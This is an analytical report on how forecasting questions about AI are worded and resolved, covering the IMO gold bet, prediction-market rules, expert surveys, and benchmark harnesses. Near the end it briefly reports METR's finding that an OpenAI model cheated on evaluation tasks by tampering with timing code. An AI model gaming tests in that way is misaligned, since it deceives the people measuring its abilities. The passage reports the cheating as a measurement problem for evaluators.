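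Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, measured how often forecasting questions should be annulled. They had AI agents write 14,073 questions about events in late 2025, kept the best 1,499 and had other agents resolve them. An expert forecaster then checked a random 100 by hand and found that 3 should have been annulled. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the required figures for the other two. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated annulment rate is 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%.

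Bosse and colleagues give a historical rate of about 8% for human-written questions on Metaculus, but don't show how they calculated it. That figure lies inside their own interval, yet they treat the comparison as a success for the machine-written questions. The machine-written questions also had at most about three months to go wrong, whereas many Metaculus questions stay open for years. None of the twelve topics in the set was AI, where terms and tests change unusually fast, so neither figure can safely be applied to questions about AGI.

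The automated resolver made 4 errors in the 100 checked questions, for an estimated error rate of 4.9% (interval 1.6% to 9.8%). Two were wrong yes-or-no answers and two were missed annulments. The resolver answered far too many questions that it should have annulled. It annulled only 5 across the whole set, while a true rate of 3.9% would imply about 58. Some of the agents accepted search results without checking whether the rules allowed that source. They also struggled to confirm that an obscure event had *not* happened, since a search may find nothing only because nobody reported it.

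### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school pupils attempt six hard problems over two days. In 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, looked for a prediction they disagreed on. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at an IMO up to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. They bet credibility rather than money. If Yudkowsky's figure is taken as 16%, a gold medal should double an observer's trust in him relative to Christiano (16 ÷ 8), while a failure should raise Christiano's relative standing by about a tenth (92 ÷ 84).

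The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was based on a disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. It would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so the market's creator didn't have to judge any mathematics. But the rule also allowed Yudkowsky, who stood to gain from a yes, to trigger one by himself.

The question's title originally ended "by 2025", which could mean before the year began or before it ended. An edit on 25 July 2024 changed it to "by the end of 2025". That same day, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had reached silver-medal standard, so the deadline had just become important. The edit matched the description, which already included the 2025 olympiad. But for anyone who had read only the title and assumed a December 2024 deadline, the bet now covered an additional olympiad.

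The new title raised a different problem, because the last olympiad took place in July. Traders argued over whether a newer model could qualify by sitting the 2024 papers if its developer confirmed that it had never seen them. Some thought this would satisfy the spirit of the bet. Others pointed to the condition that the AI be "built before the IMO", which guards against a model that has learned the published answers. Christiano decided that only the 2025 olympiad would count, according to the comments on Manifold.

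Before the results were known, Christiano posted a much longer statement of what would make him concede. It covered the points traders were most likely to dispute.

The AI had to work within the contestants' limit of 4.5 hours a day. If a company reported times only for the problems it solved, Christiano would assume that the system had divided its time equally among the problems it had not yet solved. Suppose it solved one problem on the second day almost instantly, solved another in two hours, and never solved the third. Christiano would assume it had also spent two hours on the third, for a total of four, which is within the limit. If the reported time for the second problem were three hours, the assumed total would be six, and that solution would not count.

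The company could grade its own proofs, and Christiano would accept the result if it looked defensible. If the grading was seriously in doubt, he would resolve the question to his own estimate of the probability that enough proofs deserved full marks to earn gold. He would give no partial credit for incomplete solutions.

The proofs could be in natural language or in a formal language that a computer can check. People could translate the problems for a formal attempt, but the translation must not make them easier or supply an answer the contestant was supposed to find.

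The developers also had to finalize the software and settings before the olympiad. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report only the best, but a hundred companies could each make one.

Christiano asked only for a credible public announcement, so the AI did not have to be publicly released. The IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal that he and Yudkowsky had drawn on, required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky had called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle", since a system could have the ability while its owner kept it private.

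OpenAI and Google announced gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), each scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that they solved the same five problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so neither company needed partial credit. Both companies' models worked in natural language.

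The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs. OpenAI did not take part in the official process and had three former medallists grade its proofs, accepting a score only when all three agreed. OpenAI reported that its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Someone who insisted on official grading could ignore OpenAI's result and rely on Google's.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons between these scores and those of pupils. He noted that a team's results could change greatly if its leader allowed extra time, rewrote the questions, gave hints, submitted only the best of several attempts or silently withdrew after failing. He declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest. Christiano's terms covered time, rewriting and repeated attempts, but did not require companies to report failures.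 They also did not cover hints, and Google had given its model some general advice on olympiad problems and a collection of good solutions to earlier ones.

The market rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement and resolved yes once Christiano confirmed that an AI had succeeded. His word carried weight because conceding damaged his credibility, whereas claiming victory would not have damaged Yudkowsky's. According to Manifold, a parallel copy with the same title had already resolved N/A the previous December, so a researcher collecting outcomes by title could find two different ones.

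### One medal, several answers

Other markets on the same achievement had different rules. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* excluded both companies' experimental models. Its author ruled no because the best public models fell far short of gold in MathArena, an independent evaluation. Unusually, the author also promised to pay yes bettors double their lost winnings if somebody found a prompting method that got one of those models to gold on the 2025 problems and worked about as well on the 2026 ones.

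Polymarket's question, which Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* reproduces, had a title much like Manifold's but relied on two named sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad, a prize funded by the trading firm XTX Markets. Both sought openly shared systems. Traders had bet about $1 million, and the last listed trades priced "no" at 99.9 cents. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* similarly relied on the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets.

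Before the contest, a trader in Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* market noticed that AI's chance was 30% on real-money markets and 70% on Manifold. Another trader suggested that the real-money questions were probably about open-source AI. If so, much of the gap came from differences in the rules, and an average of the two prices would not have been a valid forecast for either question.

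### A leaderboard with two rankings

Markets on the "best AI model" can turn on how a leaderboard is scored, though they seem easier to settle because they use a public table. The table is usually Arena, formerly LMSYS Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings and bullet points. A setting called style control adjusts the scores for this preference, and switching it on or off can change which model comes first.

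In August 2025 Polymarket traders disagreed sharply about which company would have the best AI model at the end of the month. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that it ranked first in every category on the leaderboard. By the middle of the month OpenAI's price had reached 73%, according to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026), but the market paid out on Google. The rules, given in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, specified the ranking with style control off.

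The leaderboard's default view had style control on. The swing most likely happened because many traders saw GPT-5 at the top of the default page and only later checked the rule. Kalshi's price for GPT-5 peaked at just 32%. For September, Polymarket offered a separate market that used the default view (Accrue, *Will Company I have the top AI model on September 30?*), so the same company could be "best" in one market and second in the other.

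Kalshi and Polymarket both turned style control off, but they used different leaderboard columns. Kalshi used a rank that allows for statistical uncertainty, and Polymarket used the raw score. DeFi Rate notes that the two columns had always produced the same winner but might not in a close race. Polymarket broke ties alphabetically, so Google would have won a tie with xAI.

Polymarket's rules have grown longer since then. *Best AI model on August 31?* (2026) specifies the web page, column and filter to use, and excludes models that the leaderboard marks "AutoEval". If the page is offline at the deadline, resolution is delayed until it returns. If the page disappears for good, the market resolves to "Other". The two favourites, "claude-opus-5-high" at 53% and "claude-opus-5-max" at 45%, were settings of a single model, so the outcome depended partly on how the leaderboard listed them.

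Kalshi has a similar contract on coding scores at LiveBench, a site that regularly rewrites its test questions. It pays on the company in first place at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026 and ignores any later correction, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). If a company outside the nine listed ones is first, all nine contracts pay nothing. In August, a model from the unlisted company Abacus.AI was in fifth place, and a panel of eight forecasters put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%. Anyone who treats the nine prices as a full set of probabilities will leave that outcome out.

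### Judges with a stake in the answer

Even a precise rule depends on the honesty of whoever applies it. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of the token holders who settle Polymarket's disputes. At least 60% of active voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts, and in about a fifth of disputes at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest holders had more than half the votes. Polymarket had over 1,150 disputed markets in 2026 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025.

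Barron's (2026) found such conflicts more often. In a random sample of 50 markets that token holders had settled, 36 involved voters with active bets, all of whom sided with their own bets. One prominent voter defended the practice by saying that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". The two investigations probably covered different periods and matched accounts differently, so the true share of markets with such conflicts is uncertain. A person who sincerely expects a yes will both bet on it and vote for it, so even a perfect match between bets and votes does not prove dishonesty.

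The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft had the same weakness, with far more money involved. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. The board could therefore end some of Microsoft's rights by deciding that OpenAI had reached AGI, a term its charter defines only loosely.

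In December 2024, *The Information* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit. Profits already earned seem much easier to verify than general intelligence, but this definition depended on what the systems could earn, so someone still had to forecast profits. The definition was also a poor measure of intelligence, since a modest system with a monopoly might reach $100 billion more easily than a brilliant one in a competitive market.

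In October 2025, a new agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI moved the final decision from OpenAI to an independent panel of experts, which would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies also made less depend on the verdict. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the panel confirmed AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirmed AGI before then. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give them a definition of AGI.

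The panel no longer has that role, because a fixed term has replaced the AGI trigger, Huxiu reported. The two companies had strong reasons to define AGI precisely, and the lawyers to do it, but they settled on a date instead. Greg Brockman's suggestion in September 2026 that AGI had arrived therefore did not start a contractual dispute.

### Discretion and literal rules

The case for literal rules is that forecasters can know in advance what they are predicting. A judge with discretion may be biased or may understand the question differently from the forecasters. The August 2025 leaderboard market surprised many traders, but anyone could have read the rule beforehand, and the payout did not depend on anyone's opinion of GPT-5.

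Literal wording does not always produce a single answer. Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit. DL News reported that one side argued that the criteria depended on what the media called his outfit, and that the media had called it a suit. The other side pointed to the jacket's unusual cut and to an earlier ruling that a similar outfit was not a suit. Both sides had reasonable arguments, and the voters chose no.

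Dates can cause the same problem. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) describes a market on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. On a plain reading the answer is yes, because the sale came before the deadline, but "Yes" shares cost only 12 cents while the token holders prepared to vote. An AI company could create the same problem by finishing a model in December and announcing it in January. Resolution criteria should state whether the event or its announcement must meet the deadline.

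Discretion is most useful when nobody runs the test that a question requires. Suppose that someone in 2000 predicted that by 2020 a program could reach superhuman skill at Othello purely by playing against itself. The methods that mastered Go could almost certainly have done it, but under a literal rule the forecast would be wrong if nobody had tried. A panel of experts could rule on what was possible. The Metaculus question that depends on someone playing *Montezuma's Revenge* has a similar problem.

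Discretion is most dangerous when the judge interprets the rules after seeing the result, and Christiano largely avoided this by publishing his terms first. Yes was trading at about 45% after he published them, and anyone who disliked his reading could still sell. He could not cover everything, and he said he doubted most of his clarifications would matter. But by the time the scores arrived, he had already committed to a position on time limits and self-grading, the two points a reluctant loser could most easily have used to avoid conceding.

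## What expert surveys show about wording

Surveys can measure how much people disagree about what a target means, long before a judge has to rule on it. If researchers randomly assign experts to one of two versions of a question, both groups are forecasting the same future, so a large difference between their answers has to come from the wording. The largest survey of AI researchers includes two questions that ought to have nearly the same answer, but the answers were 69 years apart.

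### How the survey worked

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report an October 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. They offered $50 and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. About 15% replied, giving 2,778 respondents. These were experts in AI research rather than forecasting, and only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI might arrive.

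Most questions went to random subsets of the respondents. For each milestone, a respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points. This gave Fᵢ(t), the probability that respondent i would assign to the milestone within t years. They then averaged the curves of all n respondents:

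F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

The published date is the year in which F(t), the average of the respondents' probability curves, reaches 50%. Reports often call it the median forecast, but the middle respondent may have given quite a different date. The average is sensitive to people who expect a very long wait, and an answer of "never" was counted as 100 million years. If three respondents in ten give almost no chance this century, the other seven must average 71% before F(t) reaches 50%.

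### Tasks and occupations

One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about full automation of labor (FAOL), which is reached when "all occupations are fully automatable", again by machines that are better and cheaper than people. Both excluded work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

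HLMI seems to imply FAOL, because an occupation consists largely of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, operates and supervises trainees. Machines that beat people at every task would beat them at all of these. The probability of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the probability of HLMI. HLMI might come later than FAOL, since some tasks belong to no occupation.

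Respondents put them in the opposite order in 2023 and in two earlier surveys that asked the same questions. The earliest survey, conducted in 2016 and reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
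| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap at 50% | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

At the 10% level, the 2023 gap is only ten years. The 50% gap is much wider, partly because the FAOL curve rises by only 40 percentage points between 2037 and 2116, or about half a point a year. At that rate, a ten-point difference in probability moves the date by about twenty years. The two forecasts also differ widely in the probabilities they give for the same year. HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, when a straight line between the two FAOL dates would give about 15%. The real FAOL curve probably bends, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

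Wording also affects the apparent trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 26 years later. Sarma and colleagues describe the shift toward earlier dates as robust across definitions, which is true of 2022 to 2023 but not of the previous six years. The FAOL samples were small, with 97 responses in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so some of the FAOL shift may be noise.

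### Asking for a year or for a probability

A separate experiment in the 2023 survey varied only the format of the answer. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The combined curve reached 50% after 17 years in the first group and after 34 years in the second. The published date of 2047 combines the answers of both groups, which separately give dates of around 2040 and around 2057.

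Grace and colleagues do not explain the difference. The curve fitting may contribute, because someone who gives probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40% for the fixed years never names a date for 50%, so that date comes from the fitted curve. For FAOL, the last fixed year was 50 years ahead instead of 40. This mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and Grace and colleagues kept it so the results would stay comparable.

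Even the later group's 34 years was shorter than the 37 years that the 2022 survey found with both formats combined, so opinion about HLMI did move between the two surveys. A survey that repeats its wording can detect a change of opinion even if the dates depend heavily on the format.

### Why HLMI and FAOL get different dates

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap. Respondents may not think of an occupation as a sum of tasks. They may take "task" to mean something short and self-contained, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, both of which appear elsewhere in the survey. An occupation also involves deciding what to do next, working with colleagues and answering for mistakes. Consistent with this explanation, respondents expected machines to be able to replace surgeons and AI researchers later than they expected HLMI, even though HLMI by definition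 includes surgery and AI research.

The order of the questions probably widened the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Before respondents reached the FAOL question, they forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable, most often one in computing and mathematics, their own field, and forecast a date for it. FAOL cannot come before the last occupation becomes automatable, so this answer gave them a reason to choose a late date for FAOL. No such questions came before the HLMI question.

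HLMI respondents were also told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", an instruction the FAOL question lacked. This can explain only a little of the gap between the two forecasts. If the HLMI curve reaches 80% by 2116, disruption alone would hold FAOL down to 50% in that year only if respondents thought there was about a 37% chance (1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.8) that some catastrophe would stop AI research for most of a century.

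Another explanation is that respondents forecast adoption despite the instruction. "Full automation of labor" suggests a world in which people have stopped working. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes this misreading as possible, based on the researchers' experience testing the questions. Sarma and colleagues made the same mistake when they wrote that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Language models drafted most of that review and people checked it, so the mistake is only weak evidence of how human experts read the question. Adoption is also too quick to explain the whole 69-year gap. Even a forty-year lag, as long as the slowest gains from factory electrification took, would leave 29 years unexplained.

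Careless reading by itself is the least convincing explanation. About 200 of the 2,752 people who answered timing questions gave impossible probabilities, such as 40% within ten years and 30% within twenty, but Grace and colleagues removed those answers. People who skimmed would also probably read both questions as "When will machines be better than us at everything?", which would bring the dates closer together. Random mistakes are unlikely to produce a gap of more than sixty years in the same direction three times. However, respondents may have read the labels and ignored the definitions, and the words "intelligence" and "labor" could then have led them to think of different events.

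An experiment could separate these causes. One random group would answer the HLMI question after the list of occupations, and another would answer the FAOL question without it. If the gap mostly disappeared, the order of the questions would be the main cause.

### One event under two names

A 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute provides more direct evidence that labels matter. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, compared their answers to several questions about advanced AI.

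The superforecasters gave a median chance of about 21% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only 13% to AGI by 2070, despite the extra twenty years. That survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The stricter definition is the obvious explanation for the lower probability, although only about 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question and 78 answered the later one.

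Experts also gave inconsistent forecasts for two questions that used the same growth threshold. The follow-up survey defined transformative AI purely as any scenario in which world GDP in one year exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. Experts gave this a median chance of 16% by 2070. When the survey asked about the same threshold without the name "transformative AI", their median was 10% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so consistent forecasters would not have given a lower median for the later date. The superforecasters' medians showed the same reversal, at 3.8% and 3%, but that difference is small enough to ignore. At least some experts were probably forecasting what "transformative AI" meant to them rather than the GDP threshold in the question.

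Wording can matter even more when probabilities are very small. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million when the question included example odds of rare events.

### A panel that predicts its own verdict

The institute has since built a standing panel of 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations, who answer a new set of questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Many of the questions are about plain quantities, and some of those forecasts have already proved wrong. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than that on the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026.

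One question was about AI progress in general. It described three scenarios for the end of 2030, all concerned with what AI could do and not with how widely people used it:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and in some homes a robot can make coffee and load the dishwasher.
- The moderate scenario lies in between.
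- In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

Respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. They did not give the probability of each scenario. The average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues first reported these averages as probabilities, writing that the average expert thought there was "a 23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario.

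In November 2025 Yarrow Bouchard, an Effective Altruism Forum user, criticised the scenarios and the method. Bouchard thought the slow scenario described something close to AGI and was a strange choice for the lowest option. Metaculus users, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no option that matched their view, and the list might have led them to think of rapid progress as normal.

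The objection to the method was that a share of votes is not a probability. The pseudonymous blogger titotal gives an example in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Because the institute scores by squared error, the expert's best answer is 36% rather than 23%. Under absolute error, it would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

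Experts with very different beliefs can also give the same answer. One who says 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will be unanimous either way, while another may expect the panel to split evenly whatever happens. Many respondents probably missed the distinction, since the question was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster admitted to answering the simpler question about probability.

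The Forecasting Research Institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also corrected *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had announced the panel. But copies of the first version, which contained the phrase "a 23% chance", still circulate.

The researchers defended the design because a forecast of a vote count can be scored even if people in 2030 disagree about which scenario came true, while a direct probability could not. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that a stubborn panelist might call progress rapid whatever happened, and that it would still be useful to know what this person expected the others to say. He also pointed out that none of the report's five main findings depended on the question. Another co-author replied that "best match" covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario, and that some people believed the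 slow scenario had already arrived.

That last remark supports the critics more than the authors. If one reader takes a description to mean near-AGI and another takes it to mean the technology of 2025, their votes in 2030 will partly measure how they read it. The survey did need something it could score, but a second question would have provided that. titotal suggested asking experts first for their own probability and then for a forecast of the panel's vote, so that nobody has to infer one from the other.

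### The June 2026 dates

The panel's next widely quoted result was a date for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The event to forecast was that more than half of the panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists.

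The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The superforecasters' date matches the 2023 date for HLMI only by coincidence.

| | HLMI, 2023 survey | AGI, 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task, including physical ones | Non-physical tasks only |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
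| Cost | Cheaper than people | Up to five times the cost of people |
| Availability | Feasible | On sale |
| Who decides | Nobody | A majority of the panel |
| Assumption | No major disruption to science | The event happens before 2100 |
| Respondents | AI authors | Experts from several fields, or superforecasters |

The last assumption alone can move the date by several years. Without it, a forecaster who held the experts' median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065, the experts' 75% date (0.8 × 75%). This forecaster's chance of AGI would therefore pass 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

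Two other differences make the panel's AGI easier to reach than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. The need for a commercial product and a majority vote could delay it. The two dates alone don't show whether the 2026 experts were more cautious than the 2023 researchers or were forecasting a different event. The panel is planned as a three-year survey, so somebody would have to reconvene or replace it to rule on AGI in 2050. The institute's own post is also inconsistent about the milestone, since a footnote paraphrases it as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a different standard from the 90th percentile.

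Another question in the same round, closer to transformative AI, used the writer Nate Silver's scale, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, while their medians for AGI imply a chance of only about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 25%). The panel therefore seems to think AI could transform society before it masters every office job. Someone who saw only the headline date of 2050 would expect much less from the 2030s than the panel did.

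### What a gap between wordings can prove

A gap like the one between HLMI and FAOL shows that respondents don't interpret a definition consistently. The two events, as defined, should almost coincide, but respondents' forecasts put them many decades apart. Quoting either date to the exact year therefore implies more precision than the survey supports.

But the survey cannot show which definition is right. Even if machines reached HLMI in 2047, as forecast, that would not make HLMI a better target than FAOL for someone planning a pension system or a research programme. Averaging the two dates doesn't help, because 2081 would be a forecast of an event that nobody defined. Matching answers would not have proved that the wording was clear, since both groups could have misread it in the same way. Forecast users have to choose a definition for other reasons, such as which event would change their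 plans, and should then use only answers to a question about that event.

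## Benchmark scores and combined capability indices

Forecasters can avoid much of the trouble with definitions by predicting a published number, such as a benchmark score, which people can read without agreeing on what "intelligence" or "labor" means. But a score depends on the test procedure as well as the model, and the procedure can change after a forecaster has committed to a threshold.

### How testers produce a score

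Anyone who runs a benchmark makes at least five choices:

- the tasks, including whether they come from a public or a hidden set;
- the harness;
- the number of attempts, and whether the first or the best one counts;
- the budget, meaning how long the model may reason or how much the tester will spend;
- the grader, the person or program that decides what counts as success.

The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its score. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one try. If it gets five independent tries at each task and the tester counts the best, its expected score is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵).

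ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar game-like environments, shows why the grader matters. A grader that checked only for completion would give full marks to a model that took thousands of unnecessary moves to finish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test also measures how many actions a player takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

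### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The two harnesses that ARC Prize used for GPT-6 Astra differ in what the model can remember. The standard one carried forward only the notes that Astra chose to keep. The other, called the provider adapter, preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize repeated the test at six levels of reasoning effort and published each score with its cost, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

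| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

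Changing the effort setting moved the score by 45 percentage points with the standard harness and by about three with the adapter. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra with the standard harness and maximum effort by 34 points. A $30,000 spending cap would admit only one of the six standard-harness runs, the one at maximum effort, because the lower settings cost more.

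Suppose that a question written in early 2026 asked, "Will an AI model score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027?" Astra's September results would resolve it differently depending on the small print:

- If the rules required the standard harness, the 62.7% would not count and the question would stay open.
- If the rules accepted any score that ARC Prize had measured, the question would resolve yes.
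- If the rules referred only to "the leaderboard", a judge would have to choose, because ARC Prize decided after testing Astra to list both kinds of result there.

Rules that accepted any harness would also have allowed a system built by Nvidia, which took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The ARC Prize contest also requires winning programs to be open source and able to run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%, while OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the provider adapter.

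Both harnesses are legitimate. The standard one allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the test with it. The adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on, so its results are closer to what customers can get from the model. A forecaster interested in economic effects should probably prefer the adapter, but one tracking progress over time needs to use the same harness throughout. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol was tested with the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

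### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% figure and said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Emily Forlini of *Fortune* compared archived copies of the announcement and found that five other metrics had changed, according to The Next Web. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it made things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's competing model, Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell.

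OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI also thought late changes were routine, and proposed that companies say what they changed. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more suspicious and noted that OpenAI had not even disclosed the number of items in its hallucination test. With 200 items, a rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of nearly three points, so 2% could be a chance result. With 5,000 items, the margin is about half a point, and chance would be a poor explanation.

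A question that resolves by "the developer's announcement" could therefore have had different answers at different times on the same day. Its rules should specify a time or an archived copy of the announcement.

### Wrong answers, leaked tasks and cheating

Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, was for years the standard measure of language models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, which puts the practical limit near 93%. A forecast of "95% on MMLU" could then come true only if a model had learned some of the wrong answers in the key.

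Faulty graders can also lower the maximum score on a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, and automatic tests check each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI explained why it had stopped using the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that its model often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a flawless programmer might score only around 84%.

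The same audit found contamination, meaning that test items or their answers were in a model's training data. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions from memory, so a high score might reflect recall as much as skill. In late 2025 ARC Prize noticed a milder form of contamination, in which Google's Gemini 3 referred to the correct colours in a puzzle that the prompt had presented only as numbers. The model had evidently learned the format of the test, though not necessarily the answers to the hidden tasks. Developers have a strong reason to train on this format because the test has become a public measure of progress. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that four leading AI companies published ARC-AGI scores with their models in 2025.

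Models can also cheat during the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. For example, when the model had to make a program faster, it sometimes tampered with the timing instead. On a larger collection of software tasks, METR caught it cheating in fewer than 1% of runs. Counting such runs as successes gives a higher score than counting them as failures, and discarding them may give a third result. Few forecasting questions specify which method to use.

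### Saturation and new versions

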